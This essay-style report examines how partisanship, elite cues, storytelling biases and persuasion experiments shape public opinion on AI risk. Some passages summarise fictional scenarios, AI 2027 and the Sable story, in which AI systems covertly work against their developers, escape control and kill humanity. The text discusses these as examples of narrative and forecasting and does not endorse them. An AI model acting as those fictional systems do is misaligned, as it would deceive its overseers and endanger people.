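The choice of policy tool can also divide the parties. In 2019, Illinois passed a law that required employers to tell job applicants when they used AI to analyse video interviews, and to ask for consent. Both parties supported it. A 2021 amendment required some companies that used AI in hiring to report applicants' race to the state. A small bloc of Republicans voted against the amendment, even though it had no enforcement provisions. Survey data on legislators fits this pattern: 67% of Democrats preferred formal regulation of AI, compared with 38% of Republicans.

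Who takes part in a debate also matters to whether it divides the parties. When Colorado debated the use of AI in insurance in 2021, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups spoke in favour of regulation, and ten insurance associations opposed it or asked for major exemptions. No academics gave evidence, and the vote followed party lines. When the state considered restrictions on facial recognition a year later, six academics supported them and only two witnesses opposed them. That bill passed with votes from some Republicans, including some who had spoken against the insurance bill.

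The fourth trigger is the policy area people attach AI to. Jacobson and colleagues call the search for a less divisive area "subsystem shopping". They think the facial recognition bill avoided becoming another argument about crime partly because it covered schools as well as the police.

These cases make the triggers plausible but cannot show how much each one matters, because several changed at once. Colorado's two bills differed in their witnesses, how central race was to the debate, and whether they regulated businesses or public bodies. All four cases are laws that passed, so they would not include a trigger strong enough to stop a bill. Business interests sometimes mattered too. A trade association for bail insurers helped write the Idaho bill, because its members lose customers when software lets more people go free without bail.

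The agreement may also have been shallow. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that Republicans accepted weak rules to avoid stricter ones, while Democrats accepted them as a first step towards stricter ones. If so, the agreement could end as soon as someone proposed another law.

The triggers fit the pattern in the 2026 polls, where the parties differ most about AI when the question concerns something they already argue about. But voters do not always follow their politicians. In the survey of legislators, 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits. Jacobson and colleagues cite research in which, surprisingly, Democratic members of the public were more willing than Republicans to support predictive policing.

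### What leaders and campaign groups signal

Voters can only follow cues from political elites if they receive them, and so far the cues on AI have been mixed. Republican leaders have mostly favoured developing AI quickly. At the Paris AI summit in 2025, Vice President Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and opposes a slowdown because China might overtake the United States. On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill in September 2026 to ban the development of superintelligence.

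But some prominent figures have broken with their side. Steve Bannon, a close ally of Trump, and Sanders have both called for federal action on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Trump himself signed a voluntary agreement with AI companies in late September under which they would police themselves. A Republican voter who looks to Bannon and Trump for guidance could reasonably come away favoring either federal action or self-policing.

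The industry's campaign groups have also avoided choosing a party. Leading the Future, a network of political fundraising groups that favours light regulation, started in August 2025 and says it raised $125 million in five months. It supports Democrats through one affiliate, Think Big, and Republicans through another, American Mission. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the two largest AI networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries and then largely stopped. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. Groups that want friends in both parties have a reason to keep AI from becoming a party issue, but their money also gives candidates in either party something to campaign against.

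Supporting stricter guardrails on AI would probably win votes. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that 71% of voters in late September preferred candidates who did so, while 51% intended to vote for a Democrat. Even if all of those Democratic voters preferred such candidates, at least four in ten of the other voters (20 of the remaining 49 points) must have preferred them too. A Republican candidate who repeated Trump's position would risk losing some of these voters, but the risk may be small because voters do not yet rank AI high among the issues that decide their vote.

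Voters may react against the other party's leaders as well as follow their own. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2021) argue that Republican voters became more sceptical about climate change partly in reaction to Democratic politicians, whose support for climate action was prominent in the news. Signals of agreement between politicians of both parties weakened this backlash.

The timing of changes in Pew's surveys suggests that something similar may have happened with AI, with the parties reversed. Concern among Democrats was 46% in both 2023 and 2024, then rose by 10 points. Trump returned to the White House in January 2025. Republicans had already become less concerned by 2024, when Joe Biden was still president, and their concern fell by only one point between June 2025 and June 2026. If leaders influenced voters, Democrats may have moved away from Trump more than Republicans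 moved towards him.

The evidence for this is circumstantial. AI also improved a lot in those years, companies built more data centres, and people heard more about lost jobs. Any of these could have worried Democrats more than Republicans even if Trump had said nothing about AI. Experiments that attach different sources to the same message can test the influence of leaders more directly. If people respond to messages about AI as they do to messages about climate change, a warning from Sanders alone could make some Republicans less worried, while the same warning from Sanders and Bannon together would be less likely to do so.

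## Why are simple stories about AI so convincing?

People can also come to believe something about AI because they heard a good story, whoever told it. *Narrative Transportation* (Green and Appel, 2024) uses a definition of narrative with three elements: characters, events that unfold over time, and causes that link them. In a typical story about AI risk, a company races a rival, skips a safety test and loses control of its system, which causes a disaster by 2040. The forecast "AI will cause a disaster by 2040" has no characters or chain of causes. The story describes only one of many ways the forecast could come true, so it cannot be more probable than the forecast, but many people would still find it more convincing.

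### Why detail makes a forecast feel likelier

Two things can never be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. Judging otherwise is called the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) demonstrated it in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* with an invented woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 students which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of these students, 85% chose the second, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

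Tversky and Kahneman thought people were judging how well each description resembled Linda. Some students might also have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, so Tversky and Kahneman changed it to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". In a new group, 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. When students could win $10 by betting on the right description, 56% bet on the wrong one. Training helped, since only 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the mistake on a similar test.

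A plausible cause, like a good resemblance, can make a more detailed story seem more likely. When students were asked about a man picked at random from a health survey, 58% thought he was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. The figure fell to 29% when the question was whether one man had had a heart attack and another, unrelated man was over 55, which removed the causal link but kept the amount of detail the same.

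Professional forecasters made the same kind of error. At a congress in Istanbul in July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of them how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The average answers (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, more than three times as high. In *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky applied the lesson to futurists and invited readers to count the details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction.

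Critics think the fallacy depends on how researchers ask the question. According to Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that many such biases disappear when a question is about frequencies instead of probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman had found something similar. When they asked students what percentage of men in a survey had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the second a higher figure. Only 25% did so when asked how many men out of 100 fitted each description. This limits the fallacy, but people seldom discuss the future of AI in terms of frequencies.

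The forecasters in Istanbul also have a partial defence. None of them saw both questions, so none contradicted themselves. Those who read only about the suspension may not have thought of an invasion, and the others had a good reason to raise their estimate once they were reminded of one. The first group's estimate was still too low, because the chance of a suspension includes every way it could come about. A detailed story about AI can likewise make people overestimate the chance of one path to an outcome, or show them that they had been underestimating the chance of the outcome itself.

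### Imagining and explaining

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one minute, students in Tversky and Kahneman's study listed an average of 6.4 seven-letter words ending in "ing", but only 2.9 with "n" as the sixth letter, even though every word of the first kind is also one of the second. Other students wrongly estimated that four pages of a novel would contain more words of the first kind than the second, about 13 compared with about 5.

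People also tend to think an event is more likely when they can easily imagine it. In 1985 Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues told students about a disease that was supposedly spreading on campus, and asked them to imagine having it. Students whose version had familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, thought they were more likely to catch it than those who had to imagine an inflamed liver and a malfunctioning nervous system. A robot uprising is easier to picture than a gradual transfer of decisions from officials to software, but that isn't evidence about which is more probable.

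Explaining an event also makes it seem more likely. In 1977, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and colleagues gave people a psychiatric patient's case history and asked them to explain why the patient later did something, such as commit suicide or run for political office. The researchers then revealed that they had made up the event and knew nothing about the patient's later life. People who had explained the event still considered it more likely than people who hadn't. The same thing happened when people knew from the start that the event was hypothetical.

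This is a problem for anyone who thinks about AI for a living. A researcher who spends years working out how AI could escape control may become more confident that it will, and an economist who spends years explaining why companies will be slow to adopt AI may become more confident that they will be. Some of that confidence may be justified, because working out an explanation can turn up good reasons. But Ross's participants became more confident in whichever event the researchers had them explain, so feeling that you understand how something could happen is a poor guide to whether it will.

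### Getting lost in a story

People absorbed in a story may not want to stop and ask whether each claim is true, as they can when reading an argument. *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) called this absorption "transportation" and measured it with 15 statements, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it".

In their first three experiments, students read a true story about a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. In the combined results, students who were more absorbed in the story thought such violence was more common, were more likely to want restrictions on psychiatric patients, and saw the world as less just. In the second experiment, students also marked any passage that seemed false to them, and the more absorbed students marked fewer.

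These results are only correlations. People who already thought the world was violent might have found the story more gripping, although in a follow-up with 50 students, earlier beliefs did not predict absorption. The fourth experiment was a better test because Green and Brock changed how absorbed people were. Students read about a starving boy and his dog, adrift on an iceberg, who cannot bring themselves to harm each other. Some read it as they would for pleasure, while others looked for words too difficult for a fourth-grader, which made them less absorbed. Absorption made a small difference to how much students agreed with beliefs that the story implied, such as the value of loyalty. On a seven-point scale of agreement, those who read as if for pleasure averaged 4.86, those who looked for difficult words averaged 4.65, and people who had read an unrelated story or none averaged 4.50.

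Telling students that a story was fiction hardly made it less persuasive. In the first three experiments, many of them forgot or misremembered what they had been told. In the fourth, nearly all of them knew, and the story was as persuasive when presented as fiction as when presented as history.

A later paper, *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020), combined 14 studies that compared a single story with a non-narrative message, such as a list of reasons. The stories changed attitudes and intentions more than the non-narrative messages did, both immediately and at follow-up, but they did not have a greater effect on beliefs. If this is also true of AI, a gripping story about a catastrophe may do more than a dry report to change what people want done about AI, but no more to convince them that the catastrophe is probable.

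Readers keep some touch with reality even when a story absorbs them. Green and Appel describe research in which people who were more absorbed also thought more about themselves and the real world. They add that readers may become critical when a story contradicts their own experience. A nurse would probably notice mistakes in a story about a hospital, but readers are less likely to notice mistakes in a story about a superintelligence, because nobody has experience of one.

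In his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky warned against treating fiction as evidence. Screenwriters choose events because they make a good film, so *The Terminator* is not even one observation of how AI behaves. By the same reasoning, it is a mistake to dismiss a danger because it sounds like a film. Yudkowsky has since used fiction himself in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares, which includes an invented story about an AI called Sable that wipes out humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares say that only the ending is a prediction, not the details, but if Green and Brock are right, a disclaimer like this may do little to weaken the story's effect.

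### How stories spread

A story also has to reach people. In *Narrative Economics* (2019), the economist Robert Shiller compares popular stories to diseases. People hear a story, pass it on for a while, and then lose interest. The story spreads as long as people pass it on faster than they forget it.

A slightly more appealing story can reach far more people. If each person who hears a story passes it on to 1.2 others on average, the tenth round of telling will reach about six times as many people as first told it (1.2 multiplied by itself ten times is about 6.2). If each person passes it on to only 0.8 others, the tenth round will reach about a tenth as many. Whether the story is true affects its spread only if it changes how often people repeat it. The AI stories that most people hear are therefore the ones people are most likely to repeat, and a forecast full of qualifications is unlikely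 to be among them.

One of Shiller's main examples is the fear that machines will take people's jobs, which has returned in new forms since the nineteenth century. He thinks it made the Great Depression worse, because people who feared for their jobs spent less. His evidence is largely counts of how often certain phrases appeared in newspapers and books. These counts can show when a story was popular, but it is harder to tell from them whether the story affected the economy or people repeated it because the economy was already doing badly.

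### What four texts put in and leave out

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared texts from three camps: *The Problem*, by Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI); Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*; and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru founded to study AI independently of large technology companies. Oldenburg and Papyshev treat each text as a sociotechnical imaginary, meaning a shared vision of a desirable future that science and technology help to bring about.

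The table below uses *AI 2027* for the extinction camp, because it tells a fuller story than MIRI's text, and adds *AI as Normal Technology*. Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds AI systems that speed up AI research, while a Chinese rival tries to catch up. By late 2027, OpenBrain's staff have evidence that their most advanced system is working against them, and a small committee has to decide whether to keep using it. In one ending, the committee keeps using the system, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the committee slows down and humans keep control, although a few people end up with enormous power.

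| Text | Cause | Main actors | Remedy | Largely left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | AI speeds up AI research during a race | Two companies, two governments and the AI systems | Slow down when there are signs of danger | Most other countries; slow adoption by ordinary organisations |
| *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* | Markets and technology feed each other's growth | Entrepreneurs, opposed by regulators and sceptics | Build more and remove obstacles | People who lose from new technology |
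| DAIR's research philosophy | Unequal power decides what researchers build | Companies and funders; marginalised communities | Let communities lead research, and refuse harmful projects | AI far more capable than today's; how to stop others from building it |
| *AI as Normal Technology* | Organisations take time to change | Firms, workers, regulators and the public | Make society more resilient | AI that does great harm before anyone has widely adopted it |

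One text often leaves out the main subject of another. Slow adoption plays little part in *AI 2027*, but most of *AI as Normal Technology* depends on it. Danger inside a laboratory is central to *AI 2027*, and Narayanan and Kapoor now admit they neglected it in *AI as Normal Technology*. Some omissions are reasonable. DAIR's text describes how to do research, so nobody should expect it to forecast superintelligence.

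Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three texts they studied treat the future as fixed unless people adopt the writer's remedy. MIRI expects catastrophe without a global "off switch", Andreessen expects stagnation if governments restrain markets, and DAIR expects AI to deepen inequality unless communities take control of research. Oldenburg and Papyshev call this determinism, but the word seems too strong because all three texts allow that people can still change the outcome. Their better point is that each text offers only one remedy.

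Their evidence is also limited to one text per camp. They think similar assumptions appear in government policy, such as the 2023 US executive order on AI, which used the amount of computing power that goes into a model as a sign of danger. But they say they do not know how such ideas reach policymakers, so their study does not show that the stories shaped the rules.

### The plot of the apocalypse

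In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) finds that stories about AI have the same six parts as much older religious accounts of the end of the world: a flawed world, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, people lose their jobs during the time of suffering, misaligned superintelligence threatens everyone's survival, and the rescuer is the researcher who solves alignment.

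The comparison may help explain why these stories feel natural to people who grew up with religious ones. Thelot also argues that the resemblance makes the warnings less important for policy and more interesting as expressions of ancient fears. This does not follow, because a warning about nuclear war can have the same plot, with a flawed world, prophets, suffering and a last-minute rescue, and nuclear weapons are still dangerous. If people tend to fit any great danger into this plot, whether or not it is real, the resemblance is not evidence for or against the danger.

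The six parts also come from different camps. The prophecy that AI will free people from their bodies comes from optimists, and the threat of extinction comes mostly from people who fear AI. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts a catastrophe with no utopia after it.

Thelot's better argument is a list of more than 200 failed predictions of the end of the world. The list is a good reason to be suspicious of anyone who announces a date. But most of the predictions came from religious prophecy, so they are a poor comparison for a claim about how a machine will behave. Also, if anyone is alive to make the list, every past prediction of human extinction must have failed.

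### Long chains and many routes

Suppose a story about AI needs ten things to happen in turn, and each has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened. A reader who checks the steps one by one will find each of them very likely. But the chance that all ten happen is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so the story will probably go wrong somewhere. This applies to hopeful stories as much as frightening ones. For AI to cure a disease, it has to suggest a drug, the drug has to work in people, regulators have to approve it, and patients have to be able to get it.

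Ruling out one path doesn't rule out the outcome, however. Suppose a catastrophe could happen by three independent routes, each with a 20% chance. The chance that none of them happens is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, which leaves about a 49% chance of catastrophe. A critic could correctly say that each route is unlikely, and even prove that one is impossible, but the other two would still leave a 36% chance. According to Tversky and Kahneman, people who judge probabilities by imagining scenarios tend to think an outcome is more likely if it follows from a series of likely steps than if it can happen in many unlikely ways, even when the two are equally probable. They are therefore likely to believe the ten-step story too readily and worry too little about the three routes.

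Multiplying the probabilities of steps can also mislead, because almost any outcome looks unlikely when divided into enough stages. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His best-known example is an article from August 2015 in which the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. With a 50% chance of clearing each one, Trump's overall chance came to about 2%, but he won the nomination the next year.

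People can go wrong by judging each step as if the earlier ones had not happened. A candidate who has cleared five hurdles is probably stronger than people thought, so he is more likely to clear the sixth. Suppose the first step in the ten-step story has a 90% chance, but each later step has a 99% chance once the ones before it have happened. The whole story then has a chance of about 82% instead of 35%. The number of steps is also partly arbitrary. Someone who split each of the ten steps in two and gave each part a 90% chance would get 12%, despite having no new information about AI.

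Adding up routes can mislead in the same way, because routes to the same outcome often depend on a shared condition. Suppose all three routes to catastrophe require AI to become far more capable than people, which has a 25% chance. If that happens, each route has an 80% chance, independently of the others. Each route then has a 20% chance overall. Adding these gives 60%, but the chance that at least one happens is only about 25%. A writer who lists many ways for AI to go wrong, or to go right, may therefore be counting the same assumption several times.

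### What scenarios are good for

A detailed scenario can still be useful to someone who does not treat it as a probability. Tversky and Kahneman, who did most to show how scenarios mislead, accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. Scenarios also expose assumptions, so readers who doubt *AI 2027* can say which step they doubt, such as how much AI systems would speed up AI research. It is harder to find a particular step to dispute in Andreessen's claim that there is no material problem that "cannot be solved with more technology".

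*AI 2027* presented its scenario as close to the single most likely path, but did not claim that events would probably follow it. Its median estimates for the arrival of human-level AI were somewhat later than in the scenario. These statements are compatible, since the most likely of many paths can still be quite unlikely. But a date in a title is easier to remember than a qualification, and many people took 2027 to be the forecast.

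Dates also make a scenario checkable. In early 2026 the authors graded their predictions for 2025. They estimated that measurable quantities had advanced at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and judged that most of the other predictions were on track. If that pace continued, an event the scenario placed two years after publication would happen after about three.

They deserve credit for publishing a partly unfavourable result, but they graded their own work and so decided what counted as on track. The predictions for 2025 were also the least controversial part of the scenario. Someone who believed AI is a normal technology could also have expected better models and larger data centres, so getting these right is only weak evidence for one camp over the other. The camps disagree much more about later developments, such as whether AI will make AI research many times faster and whether the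 systems will then turn against the people who built them.

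## How far do messages about AI risk change people's minds?

People who have just read a warning about AI are usually somewhat more worried about it than people who have not. Researchers test this by randomly assigning people different texts. The groups are alike on average in politics, temperament and earlier beliefs, so a difference in their answers probably comes from the text. Most of these experiments measure opinions minutes after reading.

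### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics who prioritize AI's present harms often argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from problems such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain. Some participants read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to human survival. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in topic but not in style.

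People who read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing such a catastrophe than the control group did, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently care less about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they also rated AI as more capable of causing those, by 0.18 points. People in the third experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read.

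One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, so the earlier result may well have been due to chance.

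The experiments are good evidence that people can worry about both kinds of risk at once. They are weaker evidence about newspapers, funders and legislators, who have limited space, money and time. A legislator might hold hearings on superintelligence instead of biased software without thinking bias any less serious. Ratings also don't force people to set priorities. Coleman's survey found that extinction looked much less urgent when people had to rank it against other issues.

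The result pleased some people on the other side of the argument. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts it but objects to Hoes's phrase "sci-fi doom". The post takes the phrase as a sign that any bias Hoes had ran against the result, which is a fair reason to trust it a little more.

### Longer texts and different messengers

Reading a single sentence about AI does very little to change people's minds. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* reports an experiment in which some people read that AI would bring social progress and others read that it was a Pandora's box. Of those who read the hopeful sentence, 59% supported developing AI, compared with 55% of those who read the gloomy one and 58% of those who read neither. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference.

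Whole articles have had larger effects. In May 2024, researchers gave about 1,700 Americans a mock news article of just over 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI for jobs, health care, public safety and education. A control group of 1,330 people read only a definition of AI. On a seven-point scale, those who read about the risks were 0.80 points more negative about AI's future effects than the control group, and those who read about the benefits were 0.40 points more positive. Support for developing AI was 0.67 points lower among those who read about the risks and 0.24 points higher among those who read about the benefits.

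The estimates of these effects may be somewhat too high. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read, so its careless participants stayed in. The groups may therefore have differed in how careful they were as well as in what they read.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found effects of a similar size on a narrower question. Their 2,142 American participants read a text saying that AI saves energy, a text saying that it uses as much energy as whole nations, or no text. They then rated how AI would affect the environment, from −100 (bad) to 100 (good). The control group averaged 8.5. The positive text raised the average by about 21 points and the negative text lowered it by about 29. The negative text also made readers about 11 points more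 pessimistic about how AI would affect humanity, although it discussed only the environment.

Brodeur and his co-authors also varied the messenger, attributing each text to either a scientist or a news outlet. The messenger made almost no difference. The negative text lowered opinions by 28 points when attributed to a scientist and by 30 when attributed to a news outlet. In *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, Mitts and Raviv (2024) also varied both content and source, using messages about racial bias, automation and language models.

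Messengers may still matter, despite the result of the environmental experiment. Few readers would see a scientist and a journalist as belonging to opposing sides, whereas Cohen's students were responding to political parties. A text about AI from Sanders or Trump might have a very different effect.

The style of a text seems to matter less than its content. Some critics object to describing AI in human terms, such as saying that a model "thinks", because this may exaggerate its abilities. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 718 Americans seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems, with or without such wording. On 12 of 13 measures, the evidence favoured little or no difference between the versions, and on the remaining one it was inconclusive.

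Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterward, they had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing, but the evidence was inconclusive on whether they had become more worried about humans losing control. The articles may have mainly changed how people felt about AI overall, which would fit the affect heuristic.

Hou and colleagues compared these 97 people only with their own earlier answers. They used different questions about safety testing before and after the reading, so some of the change in those answers could come from the questions. The result on AI's effect on society is easier to trust because they used a single question for it.

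### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35, and then took questions. Before and after the event, Kestin and Soares asked the audience how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). About 180 people came, and 89 answered both times.

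The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the change look bigger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each, so the median could jump 20 points even if only a few people near the middle moved up. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 a lower one.

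People who knew less about the subject beforehand moved more.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The pattern is plausible, since someone who has already taken an argument into account has no reason to change their mind on hearing it again. But the first row represents only nine people moving up, and the last row only two moving down. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event, so someone who found the talk eye-opening might have decided in hindsight that they had known very little.

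The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and was far from typical even before the talk. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question that didn't assume unimpeded development was 5%. People who would never attend such a talk might find it less convincing, or might change their estimates more because they start lower. We can't tell which from the newcomers, because they had also chosen to come.

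The event also had no control group. News is unlikely to explain a change that took about an hour, so something about the evening probably caused it. The arguments may have persuaded people, but some may also have given a higher number to be polite to the speaker, even though the survey was anonymous. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If unconvinced people were more likely to leave early, the results would overstate how persuasive the talk was.

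Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these problems. A lottery could solve some of them. Half of the people who wanted to attend would hear Soares, and the other half would hear a speaker who thinks the danger is exaggerated. If both audiences left more worried, Soares's arguments could not be the whole explanation. It would also help if someone other than the speaker ran the survey.

### Whose minds change?

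The largest of these experiments tested whether people resist messages that contradict what they already believe. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 (*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, 2026). A control group read no statement, and the other participants read a statement by an invented politician about AI, automation and jobs. The optimistic politician promised new jobs and support for AI, the pessimistic one predicted job losses and promised to protect workers, and the balanced one combined the two. The table shows how each group differed from the control group, in percentage points.

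| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Mentions job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

Messages mostly changed the minds of people who disagreed with them. Only people who had been pessimistic about AI and jobs became less supportive of intervention after reading the optimistic statement. The pessimistic statement raised concern about job losses mainly among optimists. The effects did not differ significantly by political ideology, country or willingness to take risks.

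The design of the experiments partly explains why this result differs from that of the nanotechnology experiment, in which the same information pushed people with different values apart. Kahan's team gave everyone arguments on both sides, so people could dwell on the ones they liked, while two of the three statements here were one-sided. People who already wanted intervention could not move further on a yes-or-no question, so the pessimistic statement had more room to change optimists' answers. The invented politician had no party, so nobody had to side with an opponent to agree.

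Margalit and Raviv, writing in the British Journal of Political Science, also found people open to information that went against their earlier views. They hired more than 1,500 workers and randomly gave each a human or an AI "boss" to assign their tasks. Having an AI boss did not change what workers thought about the use of AI in public decisions, but reading about the technology did, even when what they read conflicted with their own experience.

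Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, registered a trial to test whether people respond differently when they think of themselves as members of a group, which none of these experiments tests. Participants reflect on an economic group they belong to, on a cultural group, or on neither, then answer questions about AI policy and divide $100 among four organisations. The trial was still under way in October 2026. With 600 to 800 participants, it can reliably detect differences between types of people only if they are about half a standard deviation or more, which is large for this kind of research. Group identity could still have a smaller effect even if the trial detects none.

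### From worry to policy

Messages about AI change people's opinions about regulation much less than their opinions about AI. In the environmental experiment, the negative text changed beliefs by 29 points but raised support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies by only 5, on a scale of the same length. In the experiment with mock articles, the article about risks made people 0.80 points more negative about AI's effects but only 0.21 points more supportive of federal regulation. Similarly, in O'Shaughnessy's survey, the benefits people expected from AI were only weakly related to their views on governing it.

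Many people already favour regulation, so messages may have less room to increase support for it. People may also judge a policy by how closely it matches what they have just read. Brodeur and his co-authors found that the positive text raised support for subsidies by 15 points, far more than it changed views on regulation. The text had described how AI saves energy in buildings, and the subsidies were for heating and cooling systems that use AI.

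Telling people that the danger is close does not seem to make the message more persuasive. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told Americans that experts expected AI to be capable of replacing many workers by 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group received no date. Among the 2,440 participants, those who read a forecast were slightly more worried about losing their jobs than the control group, but their support for retraining or a universal basic income hardly differed. Only the 2060 forecast raised worry significantly on its own. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more credible than the earlier dates.

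Campaigners also want people to act, which is even harder than getting them to agree. About 43% of Battiston's participants said they would sign a petition about AI, but only around 3% did. The pessimistic statement made people more likely to want intervention, but no more willing to sign the petition.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they argue that warnings of extinction fail to mobilise people because they are too remote from daily life, and that campaigners should talk about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. Hoes and Gilardi's participants also thought immediate harms were more likely, which fits this advice. But Battiston's pessimistic statement about jobs did not make people more willing to sign. Trippenbach and his co-authors work for organisations that try to influence opinion and policy, so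 an independent test would be valuable.

### The race with China

Opponents of regulation often present AI as a contest between nations in which domestic rules are a handicap. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls this the "arms race frame". Senator Ted Cruz, for example, argued in 2025 that the United States should beat China by innovating faster and should not burden developers with European-style regulations.

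Randomised tests of this frame are rare. The main one is in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of Zhang and Dafoe's 2019 report. Some Americans read that their country should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. Others read that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, with a quotation from either Elon Musk or the physicist Stephen Hawking. The call to stay ahead made little difference. The warning with Musk's quotation reduced support for more military investment in AI by 27%, according to the report, while the one with Hawking's had no clear effect.

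The experiment cannot show the effect of the arms race frame by itself, because everyone, including the control group, first read that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. The two warnings also differed in speaker and wording. Musk may have been more persuasive than Hawking, or readers may have responded less to Hawking's appeal to common humanity.

A newer poll suggests that the argument about falling behind China has not persuaded most voters. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters polled in April 2026 preferred stricter regulation even if it might cost the United States its lead. But the poll can't show how many people the argument persuades, because every respondent considered the same trade-off. Support for regulation might have been higher if the pollsters had not mentioned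 China.

### Do the effects last?

Battiston's team surveyed 2,991 of their participants again about two months later. The groups that had read different statements no longer differed significantly in their views on policy. If the four groups were about equal in size, the follow-up could have missed differences of up to about 5 percentage points. At first, people who had read the pessimistic statement were about 9 points more likely to want intervention than those who had read the optimistic one, so much of the effect had probably faded. The American presidential election and the collapse of the German government happened in the meantime, and may have distracted people from the short statements they had read about AI.

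The effects of other kinds of message may last longer. In Oschatz and Marker's review, which was not about AI, stories were still more persuasive than non-narrative messages at follow-up. People also hear about AI repeatedly. Someone who reads a similar warning every week may become steadily more worried, or may stop noticing. People will also read warnings and reassurances that partly cancel out, unless they follow only one camp. An experiment with a single text cannot measure these effects. Researchers would have to change what people read for months, for example by paying them to follow different newsletters, and then keep asking for their views after the payments stopped.

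## Why do experts who share the evidence still disagree?

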